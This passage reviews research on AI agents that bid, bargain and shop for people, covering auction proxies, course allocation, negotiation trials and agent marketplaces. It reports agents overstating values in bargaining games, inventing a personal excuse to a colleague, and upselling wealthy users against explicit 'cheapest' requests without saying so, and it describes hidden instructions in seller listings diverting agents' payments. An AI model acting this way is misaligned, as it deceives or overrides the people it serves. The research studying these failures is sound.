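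### Preferences used in training

People can also influence a model's text during training. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to maximise a reward based on people's judgements of replies. If those people disagree, each has a reason to exaggerate their judgements.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, consider groups, such as hospitals with different specialities, that share the cost of training one model. Each group reports its size and a reward for every possible reply, and the developer maximises the total reward while keeping the model close to its starting point. Without payments, groups can almost always gain by lying. For example, a group that mildly dislikes a reply can claim to find it worthless, which makes the trained model less likely to produce it.

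Sun and colleagues restore the incentive to report honestly by charging each group for the loss its participation causes the others, adjusted for the penalty for moving away from the original model. They also prove that small errors in measuring preferences create only small incentives to lie. If the errors are at most 0.01 and a group has five members, the group can gain at most 2 × 5 × 0.01 = 0.1 by misreporting its rewards.

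One experiment tested payments designed to make honesty optimal, using Llama 2 7B and two groups, one that wanted harmless replies and one that wanted funny ones. A second task used one group that wanted faithful summaries and another that wanted high-quality ones. In one scripted lie, a group overstated its size, and in another it exaggerated its disagreement with the other group. Both lies produced a model the lying group liked better, but they raised its payment by more than the benefit. The main practical difficulty is calculating the payments, which in principle requires training an extra model for each group with that group left out. Using models saved partway through training would take less computation, but honesty would no longer be guaranteed to be optimal.

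Charging people for their opinions is often impractical. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) look for a rule that works without payments. They show that one strategic person can make an existing method produce an almost worthless model. In their example, a person who disagrees with everyone else gains enough influence to determine the result by pretending to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody.

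Making the method strategy-proof can greatly reduce the group's average reward. In the worst case, any strategy-proof method for k people achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average, or a tenth with ten people. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that a strategy-proof method must either follow one person's preferences or choose between two fixed options. Either can be terrible for the group.

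Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this limit by restricting the problem and using medians. Suppose three people want a model's humour level to be 2, 5 and 9. If the third claims to want 100, the average rises from 5.3 to 35.7, but the median stays at 5. The person who wants 2 can move the median only by claiming to want more than 5, which moves it further from 2. Their method estimates how much each person cares about each feature, takes the median for each feature, and allows for uncertainty by choosing the model with the best worst-case result.

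The method leaves a small incentive to lie because its estimates are imperfect. The bound on that incentive is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons each person makes, so four times as many comparisons halve it. The method also requires being able to adjust every feature independently. If making a model funnier also made it less cautious, the guarantee would no longer apply, since someone might misreport their taste in humour to get a more cautious model.

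### Few tests with real model bidders

Researchers have tested these mechanisms with fixed bids, honest simulated advertisers and scripted lies. There is little evidence about what a language model would report in an auction over text if it could choose.

The closest experiment is a bargaining game in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026). Two copies of the same model discuss how to divide 100 units, then each states how much it values them. The shares are proportional to the stated values, much as influence in the token auction is proportional to the bids. With true values of 30 and 10, honest players get 75 and 25 units. If the second player claims 90 while the first stays honest, the first gets 25 and the second gets 75.

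The researchers ran 5,400 of these games with six leading models, varying the penalty for misstating a value, the instructions about honesty and the gap between the true values. The penalty had the largest effect on how often models overstated their value by more than 10%, about twice the effect of the instructions. The exception, a Llama model, barely responded to the penalty. It was the only model that didn't reason before answering.

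This suggests that most of these models would exaggerate less in a text auction if the penalty were large enough. But the experimenters knew the true values and could penalise false reports directly, while an auctioneer has to rely on payments that make lying unprofitable. Those payments can be a weak deterrent: in the MOSAIC example, doubling the reported value reduces the advertiser's gain only from 0.62 to 0.55, a difference a model might not detect. A strategy-proof rule also didn't make Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently honest in the matching experiments.

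Results from other settings are a poor substitute for a direct test. Zaman and colleagues also measured manipulation in debates, sales, committee decisions and a game about shared resources. A model's rank in one setting barely predicted its rank in another, with an average correlation of 0.055.

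## How an elicitation proxy learns what a person wants

In most of the auctions described so far, the researchers told each proxy exactly what the item was worth. A real principal has to supply that information, and there can be a lot of it when several items are for sale at once. A tablet and a stylus may be worth more as a pair than separately, while a second bicycle may add almost nothing to the value of the first. The principal therefore has a separate value for every bundle, or combination of items.

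With m items there are 2^m bundles, counting the empty one, so thirty items make more than a billion. Noam Nisan and Ilya Segal proved in 2006 that, in the worst case, any method of finding the most valuable allocation requires an amount of communication that grows exponentially with the number of items. According to *Portfolio Preference Elicitation in Institutional Crossing Markets* (2026), auctioneers usually respond by restricting the form of the bids, or by asking selected questions and using the answers to decide what to ask next.

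### Questions and bids about bundles

Suppose Carlos, the farmers' market shopper who has $7 and likes red fruit, values a red apple at $3, a strawberry at $5, both together at $7, and a banana at $0.

A value query asks what one bundle is worth. If the proxy asks Carlos about the apple and the banana together, he answers $3. A demand query proposes a bundle, gives a price for every bundle, and asks whether the person would rather have a different one. Suppose the strawberry costs $4, the apple $1 and both together $6. Carlos would gain $1 from the strawberry, $2 from the apple and $1 from both, so if the proxy proposes the strawberry, he can ask for the apple instead without stating a value.

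The proxy turns the answers into an XOR bid, a list of bundles with a value for each, from which the bidder can win only one. Carlos's list has three entries: the apple at $3, the strawberry at $5 and the pair at $7. A bundle that isn't on the list takes the highest value of any listed bundle inside it, so all three fruits together are worth $7. This rule lets three entries give a value to all eight possible bundles. An XOR bid can express any set of values in which an extra item never makes a bundle worth less, which is a reasonable restriction if Carlos can throw the banana away.

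### Learning from objections

Huang and colleagues use an auction that Sébastien Lahaie and David Parkes designed in 2004. Every proxy submits a list, and the auctioneer finds the allocation with the highest total reported value. The auctioneer then sets each person's price for each bundle at the value in their own list. Each proxy reports whether its person is satisfied. If anyone isn't, their proxy updates the list and the auctioneer starts again.

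These prices show what is missing from a list. If Carlos's list leaves out the apple, the apple costs him nothing, so he asks for it. The table shows how a conventional program without a language model would learn his preferences this way.

| Round | List so far | Carlos asks for | Program adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Empty | All three fruits | Apple and strawberry, $7 |
| 2 | One bundle | Strawberry | Strawberry, $5 |
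| 3 | Two bundles | Apple | Apple, $3 |
| 4 | Three bundles | Nothing else | – |

Everything is free in the first round, so Carlos asks for all three fruits. The program asks what they are worth together ($7) and then removes one at a time. The value falls to $5 without the apple, so the program keeps it. The value is still $7 without the banana, so the program drops it. The value falls to $3 without the strawberry, so the program keeps it.

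This method always reaches the right list if Carlos answers accurately and cares only about value minus price. But it takes four demand queries and at least six value queries to learn one person's preferences over three pieces of fruit.

### What the language model adds

Huang and colleagues' main design replaces many of these questions with guesses. The proxy opens with one question in plain language, which the model writes after reading a description of the auction. The model is instructed to obtain dollar values and to choose items that will reveal the most. In an example from an electronics auction, the proxy asks what the bidder wants to buy and the most they would pay. The bidder answers that they mainly want an Apple Pencil Pro, for up to $120, and would consider a bundle with an iPad.

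The model then uses the conversation to estimate the value of every bundle the bidder hasn't priced. The proxy multiplies these estimates by 0.75 and adds them to the list, but leaves the bidder's stated values unchanged. The auctioneer therefore receives a nearly complete list after a single answer.

When the auctioneer proposes a bundle and prices, the model chooses one of three actions. It can target a new bundle and ask the bidder for its value, check the proposal with a demand query, or tell the auctioneer that the bidder is happy. Under the prompt, the model is supposed to try new bundles aggressively at the start and target at least three to five before stopping. Oddly, the same prompt gives "happy" a high priority and the other two actions a low one.

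A hybrid version behaves like this for the first ten rounds and then switches to the conventional program. After the switch, exact answers gradually replace the guesses, and the program multiplies the remaining guesses by 0.95 each round.

### Fewer questions, with simulated bidders

The researchers tested the designs in auctions of electronics, gourmet preserves, and scooters and bicycles. Each auction had six items and three bidders, with 27 bidders in total. They measured efficiency, the total value of what the bidders received as a share of the highest total possible.

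| Proxy | Interactions with each bidder to reach 75% efficiency |
|---|---|
| Conventional program | 10 |
| Model chooses the value and demand queries | About 10 |
| Model also guesses unstated values | 4 |
| Model also asks one open question | 2 |

The headline result is approximately efficient outcomes with up to five times fewer queries, which means 2 interactions instead of 10. These outcomes still miss a quarter of the possible value. The table shows that letting the model guess values cut the interactions by more than half, while letting it pick the queries made almost no difference.

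The hybrid also eventually reached the best allocation. For the first 50 interactions, its estimates of the bidders' values were closer than the conventional program's, but the conventional program learned the exact values about ten steps sooner. Open questions are good for estimating values roughly but less useful for finding them exactly.

OpenAI's GPT-4o mini (July 2024) simulated the bidders, and no people took part. The model wrote a description of each bidder, added dollar values for particular bundles, and made up rules for valuing the others. It then used the description to work out a complete list of bundle values, and used the list to answer value and demand queries. The same model ran the proxies, so a proxy could guess a bidder's values well just because both relied on the same model's assumptions.

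For example, one simulated bidder is a digital artist called Cecilia. In her description, a ninth-generation iPad and an Apple Pencil Pro are worth $470 to her together, $350 plus $120, because the iPad gives her somewhere to draw. But that Pencil doesn't work with that iPad. A real artist would probably know this or find out, though in the experiment a proxy that made the same mistake would have counted as accurate.

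Huang and colleagues checked that Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash assigned similar values when it read the same descriptions. This shows that the descriptions are clear enough for two models to agree on, but not that people's preferences resemble the ones described or that people would be as consistent in describing themselves.

### What the auction design takes for granted

Huang and colleagues write that their analysis "assumes truthful communication between bidders and their proxies". They leave for later work people who misreport strategically, people who use language to manipulate the proxy, and errors by the model. The model's errors lowered the measured efficiency in the experiments, but the theory behind the auction doesn't cover such errors or a proxy with leanings of its own.

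The researchers suggest that free text may discourage manipulation, because it is hard to define a profitable lie in a conversation. That may be true of the opening question, but the proxy also asks for dollar values, and a person can easily define and send a false number.

The pricing rule gives bidders a reason to understate their values. In the simulated auctions, a winner pays the value on their own list, so if Carlos's proxy reports the strawberry at $5 and he wins it, he pays $5 for something worth $5 to him. He would have done better with a lower report that still won, as in a first-price auction. An appendix calls the resulting allocation incentive compatible, but the paper doesn't prove this, and the pricing rule suggests otherwise. The paper assumes that people report honestly, but whether that would be their best choice depends on the rules of the auction.

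### A proxy for choosing courses

Universities face a similar problem when they allocate places on popular courses. A student choosing five of 25 courses has 53,130 possible schedules. The Wharton School and Columbia Business School use Course Match, which gives students nearly equal amounts of artificial money and looks for course prices at which every student can get the best schedule they can afford. Students fill in a form with a value for each course and a bonus or penalty for taking particular pairs together, and they often fill it in badly.

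*LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) adds a proxy to this system. The student completes the usual form and then writes one description of their preferences in their own words. For example, a student might want classes close together to keep a day free, and might want course D or course E but not both.

The system first trains a neural network on the form to predict how much the student would value any schedule. It then improves the network using answers to about 300 queries about which of two schedules the student would prefer. A language model answers all of these queries after reading the description, whereas students answered them themselves in an earlier version.

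The model has to work through each comparison in a fixed order. It lists the courses in both schedules and how much the student wants each one, then the courses that go well together, then those that overlap, and finally it makes a choice. Llama 3.1 8B, the model in the main experiments, chose correctly 72% of the time with this structure. Without it, accuracy was 60% and the students' schedules didn't improve by a statistically significant amount.

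If the network assigns value a to schedule A and value b to schedule B, it predicts that the student prefers A with probability 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)). When a is 1 higher than b, that probability is 73%. If the language model answers "B", training raises b relative to a. The system keeps ten versions of the network and tends to ask about schedules that at least one version rates highest, because accuracy about schedules the student would never receive is of little use. Choosing comparisons this way raised the value of students' schedules by 19%, compared with 10% to 11% for three other methods, one of which chose at random.

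### Learning from answers that are often wrong

A proxy that is wrong 28% of the time sounds like a poor teacher. Soumalias and colleagues deal with this through the loss, the penalty that the network tries to minimise during training. Suppose that for any prediction, the penalty if the answer is A and the penalty if it is B always add up to the same constant, C. Let L be the penalty measured against the student's true choice, and let the language model be wrong a share η of the time. The expected penalty is then

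(1 − η)L + η(C − L) = (1 − 2η)L + ηC.

With η = 0.28 this is 0.44L + 0.28C. Whatever minimises L also minimises the whole expression, so random mistakes slow the learning down without changing the network's target. This works as long as η is below one half, meaning the model is right more than 50% of the time, and the researchers prove that the student's true values minimise the loss under that condition.

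The proof relies on the two penalties adding up to a constant. That holds exactly for only one setting of the loss, and the experiments used a different setting. Even so, schedules improved by 19% with this loss, compared with 8% with the standard loss.

The researchers also replaced the language model with simulated answers that were wrong at random, and ran 1,000 trials at each level of accuracy. Answers that were right slightly more than half the time weren't accurate enough.

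| Correct answers | Change in value of the student's schedule | Students worse off |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | +26.5% | 15% |
| 65% | +18.0% | 28% |
| 60% | +4.3% | 47% |
| 55% | −14.2% | 74% |

The changes are relative to the schedule the student would have received from the form alone. At 55% the proxy made schedules noticeably worse, although the theoretical condition was met. The proof describes what the loss favours on average, and 300 answers may be too few for the mistakes to cancel out.

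Random mistakes may also be less damaging than a language model's. Llama was right 72% of the time and raised the value of schedules by 19.3%, while simulated answers with random mistakes were right 70% of the time and raised it by 26.5%. The margin of error on Llama's 19.3% is wide (about 6.5 points either way), but a difference in this direction makes sense, because a model that is wrong about how much a student likes one course will get most comparisons involving that course wrong, even if more than half of its answers overall are right.

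### How far the course results go

In the main experiment, students did better with the proxy in 74% of cases and worse in 26%. The earlier system raised value by 14.2% after students answered 20 comparisons themselves. The proxy therefore did somewhat better than 20 human answers, but it needed about 300 answers of its own. Gains were similar, at 19% to 22%, when the researchers used ChatGPT for one or both of the model's roles. In a small pilot, OpenAI's o1 answered more than 80% of comparisons correctly, but the researchers stopped because of the cost.

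These students were also simulated. Their preferences came from a simulator that reproduces the mistakes students made on the form in a laboratory experiment, so they are better grounded than preferences a model made up. But Llama wrote their descriptions from the simulator's numbers, with instructions to cover every group of courses that overlapped or went well together and to "leave nothing out", which few real students would do.

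Shorter descriptions helped much less. When the researchers asked for about 180 words, the gain fell from 19% to 10%, and at about 80 words it was 7% and no longer statistically significant. The share of correct comparisons fell only from 72% to 68%, so a small loss of accuracy removed most of the benefit.

The gain also depended on how badly students filled in the form. When the simulated students made about half as many mistakes, and much less serious ones, the proxy improved schedules by only 4%, which could have been chance. Every course also had unlimited places, so each student received the schedule their network rated highest. The experiment therefore tested how well the system learns one student's preferences, not what happens when students compete for places.

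### Tests with people

Rusak, Manning and Horton (2025), in *AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs*, tried a similar idea with real participants. They recruited 781 people who do paid online tasks and asked each to write advice for a friend who would choose tasks for them. One wanted short tasks that worked on a phone. Another refused anything involving animals after an upsetting experience. Each participant then ranked 50 tasks and also applied for a single task, knowing that others might want it.

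A language model used each description to score every task. It judged what chance of getting their favourite task, rather than their least favourite, would make a gamble between the two as appealing to the person as getting the scored task for certain. If that chance was 70%, the task scored 0.7. The favourite came from the person's own ranking, so the model started with one correct answer.

The researchers used these preferences to assign tasks in simulated markets of 50 people. Random serial dictatorship used people's own rankings. The Hylland–Zeckhauser mechanism, in which participants spend equal budgets of artificial money on chances of getting each task, used the model's numbers. The third method used the single applications, with a random draw when several people chose the same task. Two days later, 704 participants returned and picked their favourite from the tasks these methods had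 assigned them, without knowing which method had assigned which task.

When participants had been grouped with people whose tastes differed from theirs, about 45% picked the task from their single application, 35% picked the one from random serial dictatorship, and about 20% picked the model's. When tastes overlapped heavily, the model's share rose substantially, but the most popular method was random serial dictatorship, which is simple and used people's own rankings. Rusak and colleagues nonetheless conclude that people prefer matches based on the model's numbers to simpler alternatives when competition is high.

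The comparison also changes the mechanism and the source of preferences at once. Running the same mechanism on the participants' rankings and on the model's numbers would show more clearly how well the model had learned what people wanted. Comparing the two sets of preferences directly is difficult because most participants ranked only their top choices. The model's order agreed with theirs far more than chance would predict, and agreed most for the people who put the most work into ranking.

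The same three researchers have since varied the number of options from 10 to 100. According to Strange Loop Canon's *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons*, the effort people put into ranking levelled off as the lists grew, while a written description worked about as easily for a long list as for a short one. The essay also reports a simulation in which most of the benefit came from the model reading free text and little came from its follow-up questions. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding that guessing mattered more than choosing queries.

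There may be limits to what any description can convey. A theoretical paper by Annie Liang on finding a partner, discussed in the essay, shows that if personality has enough dimensions, meeting two people in person is better than searching through any number of AI representations. This matters less in most of the markets here, because fruit and online tasks vary in fewer ways than potential spouses do.

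### Where an honest preference can still change

Even if a person answers every question honestly, both designs leave room for the market to receive something different.

| Stage | Auction proxy | Course proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Description | The person may not mention what the open question doesn't bring up | The person writes once and gets no follow-up |
| Estimate | The model guesses values for bundles nobody priced | The model answers comparisons the student never sees |
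| Report | The list mixes full stated values with reduced guesses | The network's predictions replace the student's form |
| Final check | The model can accept a bundle without asking | The student has no chance to object |

The auction proxy corrects low guesses more easily than high ones. Suppose the apple is worth $3 to Carlos. If the proxy guesses $1, the apple costs him $1 and he asks for it, which exposes the mistake. If it guesses $5, the apple looks expensive and he never mentions it. If he wins it anyway, he loses $2 unless the proxy checks with him first. This is a good reason to reduce the guesses, but if two bundles are worth the same to Carlos and he has priced only one, that one enters the auction at full value and the other at three quarters.

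In the course design, the network learns from the student's form first, which gives some protection against a bad description. But it then learns from hundreds of the model's answers, so a student who filled in the form carefully could end up with a worse schedule than the form alone would have produced, and would have no way of knowing.

Asking more questions can also introduce errors. In *The What, When and Why of AI Use in Online Preference Elicitation* (2025), researchers gave participants a language model to consult while they made choices about risk, waiting and sharing money. The model noticeably affected choices in less intuitive tasks and in those where its advice could anchor people to a particular number. An auction proxy that asks "Would you pay about $100?" might also anchor a person to that number, even if they answer honestly.

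## What is lost or added between the person and the agent

A principal can be honest and still end up with a purchase they would not have made themselves. Part of what they want may not reach the agent, because they forgot to mention it or couldn't put it into words. The agent's choice may also depend on something the principal never asked for, such as a tendency to split money evenly or an assumption about what rich people buy. A strategy-proof rule doesn't prevent either failure, because neither involves a lie.

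### Past choices and written instructions

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people describe, from revealed preferences, which an observer infers from their choices. Ellis and Huang compared the two as ways of instructing an agent. In early 2026, 267 adults in the United States each chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. They then wrote instructions for an agent that would make similar choices for them, and could look back at their own choices while writing. Their bonus could depend on an agent's choices, so they had a reason to write good instructions. Afterwards they chose from 13 new pairs, without knowing that the researchers would use these answers to score the agents.

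Each person had two agents, both running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). One saw only the person's 13 earlier choices, and the other saw only the written instructions.

| What the agent knew about the person | Later choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Two choices between easy pairs | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
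| All 13 choices | 74% |

Agents given a person's choices scored three percentage points higher than agents given instructions, a gap of less than half a question out of 13. But an agent that knew nothing about the person already scored 65%, so the instructions added six points and the choices added nine. Two choices were enough to match the instructions, as long as they came from the harder pairs of lotteries. In the easy pairs, one lottery was plainly better or worth much more on average, so most people's answers revealed little about their individual preferences.

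A standard economic model that estimates each person's attitude to risk predicted 75% of the later choices, about the same as the agent, so the agent made reasonable use of the choices it saw. Some of the remaining errors may come from inconsistency in people's own choices, because someone who finds two lotteries almost equally attractive could easily choose differently the next time.

### Why people's instructions fell short

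The instructions Claude wrote from people's choices did about as well as the choices themselves, so the missing information could be put into words. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the ones people wrote. Claude used the words "expected" and "value" about seven times as often as people did, while people used "highest" and "chance" about five times as often as Claude. Someone who writes only that they like a high chance of winning hasn't said how much money they would give up for it.

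Having a model write the instructions isn't a reliable remedy, though. When Ellis and Huang repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4, it predicted correctly 71% of the time using instructions it had written, no better than with instructions people wrote. It reached 74% with Claude's instructions.

Instructions worked worst for people whose choices don't fit expected utility theory, the usual theory of risk. Suppose someone prefers a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40. According to the theory, u(30) > 0.8 × u(40), where u is how much they value each prize. Dividing both sides by four gives 0.25 × u(30) > 0.2 × u(40), so they should also prefer a 25% chance of $30 to a 20% chance of $40. Many people choose the 20% chance of $40 instead, a pattern named after the economist Maurice Allais. The instruction "I prefer the safer option" fits their first choice but not their second.

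Ellis and Huang gave each person four opportunities to show inconsistencies of this kind. Among the quarter of people who showed none, the two agents did about equally well. Each inconsistency lowered accuracy by 4.1 points for the agent with instructions and 2.6 points for the agent with choices.

People were also poor judges of which agent served them better. The agent with choices was more accurate for 46% of them, the agent with instructions was more accurate for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Ellis and Huang asked people to pick one agent to act for them. Among those for whom one agent was more accurate, 56% picked it, which is not statistically distinguishable from chance. Most people picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so the problem was that their expectations were wrong.

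When the options are lotteries, a person's choices probably convey their preferences better than instructions do, because a few numbers describe each option completely. In the task-matching experiment, though, one online worker refused any job involving animals. The worker could state that in one sentence, but 13 choices between jobs might never reveal it.

### Different authors, different deals

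Weak instructions can affect the price in a negotiation. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) had people write instructions for buying and selling agents, then compared the agents' deals with deals people negotiated with each other. The agents' outcomes varied at least as much as the people's, although one might expect agents to make outcomes more uniform.

The researchers also paired each agent with different counterparts. Results depended systematically on who had written the agent's instructions, often more than on the information or code that the agents shared. The researchers call the skill of getting an agent to pursue one's aims "machine fluency" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Agentic interactions*, 2025). This skill varied considerably between people, and their characteristics helped predict it. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*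 (2025) sums up the finding by calling prompts "carriers of human heterogeneity". Two people who want the same thing could therefore get different deals because one is better at instructing an agent.

### Real goods for real people

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a trial of an agent market with real goods, whereas most such experiments use imaginary ones. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees, for less than ten minutes each, about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy, at what prices, and how their agents should negotiate. Each person had $100 to spend. The agents then bargained on the company's Slack without checking back with anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees handed over the goods.

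Anthropic ran the same market four times and used only one run for the actual exchange. Two runs used only Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. A broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

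The people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice, much as the lottery participants had trouble recognising the agent that served them better. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated deals by Haiku at 4.06 and deals by Opus at 4.05. Of the 28 people who had each model in one of the mixed runs, 17 preferred their results from the Opus run and 11 those from the Haiku run, a difference that could be due to chance.

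Some employees asked their agents to bargain hard and others asked them to be friendly, but this made no statistically significant difference to whether their items sold or what they paid. Sellers who asked for hard bargaining got about $6 more for their items, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher on average, which explained nearly all of the difference.

Anthropic notes that this is somewhat at odds with Imas and colleagues' results. One possible reason is that Claude interviewed everyone the same way, which may have evened out differences in people's ability to write instructions. The trial was also small, and its participants were coworkers who volunteered.

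One agent judged its principal's taste well but bought him the same model of snowboard he already owned, which was useless to him. His owning one had not come up in the interview. Another agent, arranging for its principal to spend a day with a colleague's dog, explained a delay by saying it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic describes details like this as invented and suspects that the model was imitating a person chatting online.

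### Dearer recommendations for richer users

An agent with access to someone's emails and accounts can use them to guess preferences the person never stated. Priyanshu and colleagues tested this with 32 invented users, all called Alex, who differed in their finances, job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Half were wealthy and half were struggling financially, and the other four characteristics were balanced between the two groups. In each of three markets (flights, health insurance and graduate programmes), the agent searched the same 200 options for every user and recommended five.

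The researchers measured the gap between the average prices of the options that agents recommended to wealthy users and to poorer ones. When agents could look up a user's profile, the gap for flights was $198 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $92 with GPT-5.5. For insurance, it was $284 and $122 a month, respectively. But these figures combine neutral requests with requests for a cheap option, for high quality, and for an option within a strict limit, such as a flight under $200. They therefore mix reasonable guesses with failures to follow instructions.

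When a wealthy user makes a neutral request such as "Find me a flight", an agent can reasonably guess what they would like. Recommendations for wealthy users were 35.9 percentile points higher in the price ranking than recommendations made without any personal information. Those for poorer users were only 2.4 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

Priyanshu and colleagues interpret this imbalance as upselling to people who seem to have money. It could also arise if the recommendations without personal information were already cheap, so there was little room to go lower. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because the users were invented and nobody measured which options they would have preferred.

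Priyanshu and colleagues report results from three models on requests for the cheapest flight. Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poorer ones, a gap of $208. The gap was $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Claude Opus 4.8. In the paper's results, the $208 is the difference between the two groups, but the discussion presents it as the amount above the cheapest option.

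Even a perfectly obedient agent would average more than $91, the price of the cheapest ticket, because it had to recommend five flights, but it would recommend the same five to everyone. The price gap between users therefore contradicts the request, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash it more than doubled the average price. The models seldom told users that they had considered anything besides price, so a wealthy user might not have known that cheaper flights were available.

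The other two models came much closer to doing what users asked. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest overall gap of any model for flights, but most of it seems to have come from requests that left the model to guess what the user wanted. When users gave a specific price limit, the gap fell close to zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. As in Project Deal, a number influenced the agent more reliably than a description did.

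### What the agents used to judge wealth

Hiding financial information nearly eliminated the gap, but hiding other personal details didn't help. When GPT-5.5 wasn't told a user's job, its insurance gap rose from $122 to $171 a month. Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that the model then relied more on the user's finances.

Without access to the profile, agents could still work out a user's wealth from emails. With Claude Opus 4.8, the flight gap was $248 after the model read two emails, but only $59 when it could read all ten. The other emails may have weakened the effect of the financial ones, which models tended to open first. When agents could see only the subject lines, there was no significant gap.

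Real inboxes would usually give less obvious clues. One wealthy user's tax email listed $847,000 in capital gains, while the poorer version mentioned a salary of $31,400. Every agent also had a tool for looking up the user's profile, and models trained to use tools tend to use the ones they have.

An agent can look up someone's finances without changing its recommendation much. GPT-5-nano looked them up in 87% of trials, but its flight gap was only $13. Qwen3.5-9B looked them up in 95% of trials and had a flight gap of $138.

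### Accepting the first offer

Agents can also have shopping habits that no customer asked for. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built mainly at Microsoft, where customers' agents search for businesses, talk to the businesses' agents and pay. The customers are synthetic and have exact needs, such as a plate of crispy flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music.

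A customer values a complete order at twice the average price of the items, and an incomplete one at nothing. Suppose the flautas cost $11 on average, so a complete order is worth $22. If a restaurant meets every requirement, the customer gains $13 when it charges $9 and $10 when it charges $12. If it charges $9 but has no live music, the customer loses $9.

The agents were given these requirements and told to find the best deal, but they accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and market. They rarely accepted the third. Accepting the first offer doesn't hurt the customer if the offers are equally good, but it means a business can gain more by replying quickly than by lowering its price.

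In the restaurant market, raising the number of search results from three to 100 also cut customers' total gain, by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on a minimal reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models still contacted only a few businesses. When the researchers gave the agents the three best matches instead, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. So these models could follow an exact preference, but they made mistakes when they had to search for options.

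Sellers can exploit agents too. Bansal and colleagues added false awards, invented customer reviews and hidden instructions to some businesses' descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4B, were much more vulnerable. Hidden instructions often diverted all of these three models' payments to the dishonest business. The models in all of these tests date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

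### Generosity with someone else's money

To study models' own leanings, researchers often use games in which the model doesn't represent a principal. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had ten open models play a version of the dictator game. Player A offers Player B a share of a pot of money. If B accepts, they split it that way, and if B refuses, A keeps everything. A therefore earns the most by offering nothing, but most of the models offered close to half in at least some versions of the game.

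The researchers fitted a standard formula for dislike of inequality. If p is the share offered, up to one half, the value of the offer to Player A is

(1 − p) − α(1 − 2p),

where α measures how much A dislikes getting more than B. Raising the offer by one percentage point costs A one point of the pot but narrows the difference between the players by two. If α is above one half, A does best to offer half, and if it is below one half, A does best to offer nothing. The estimates were between about 1.5 and 3.7 for eight models and about 0.2 for Llama 4 Maverick. Gemma 3 always offered zero in the basic game, so its α couldn't be estimated. By these estimates, most of the models disliked inequality more than people usually do.

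For some models, the offer depended on whether they were advising Player A or taking Player A's place.

| Model | Offer recommended as adviser | Offer made as Player A |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 44% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 51% |

This matters for delegation because someone who first asked one of these models for advice would get a poor idea of what it would do with their money.

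The even splits may partly reflect a misunderstanding of the game. Phi 4, a Microsoft model, justified an offer of 40% by noting that "offers around 40-50% are commonly accepted". That would be a good reason to offer 40% in the better-known ultimatum game, where both players get nothing if B refuses, but here a refusal would give A the whole pot. When Cook and colleagues described the same choice as a currency trade, offers generally moved towards zero. The models' reasoning suggests that the new description made them less likely to draw on information about the academic games.

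The models' preferences were less consistent when they had to decide whether to accept or reject job offers. All these results come from models that anyone can download, and Cook and colleagues deliberately left out commercial ones such as GPT-4 and Claude. The results show that a model can have its own leanings when it makes a deal, but they don't show what those leanings are in the assistants most people use.

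### How much depends on the test

A single test is weak evidence of what a model prefers if a change of wording can turn an even split into an offer of nothing. Hung (2026) tried to measure this problem in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* by asking the same models about the same outcomes in five ways. One method asked them to choose between two outcomes. Another offered points that came with an outcome, and made the outcome more intense until the model stopped taking the points. The 15 outcomes concerned the models' own treatment, such as shutdown, memory loss and human oversight.

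Hung compared models' preferences among these outcomes and found that 87.6% of the model-specific variation changed with the method used to measure them. In simulated data where the method had no effect, the average was 28%, so random noise doesn't explain the result. Similar methods agreed closely, but the rankings from choices between two outcomes had almost no correlation with those from one of the points methods (0.01) and a weak negative correlation with those from the other (−0.29).

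Hung estimates that a dependable profile of one model's preferences would require about 38 methods. Only for human oversight were the differences between models reliable enough to meet the usual standard for decisions about individual cases. The main analysis covers five of the eight models because the other three, including Claude, gave too few usable answers.

Preferences about shutdown may be less stable than preferences about flights, so the 87.6% shouldn't be applied directly to purchases. But research closer to economic choice points in the same direction. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the preferences researchers assigned to models, or measured in separate tests, only partly predicted how the models balanced competing aims in games where the outcome also depended on other players. A model that looks cautious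 or fair in a questionnaire could therefore behave differently in an auction.

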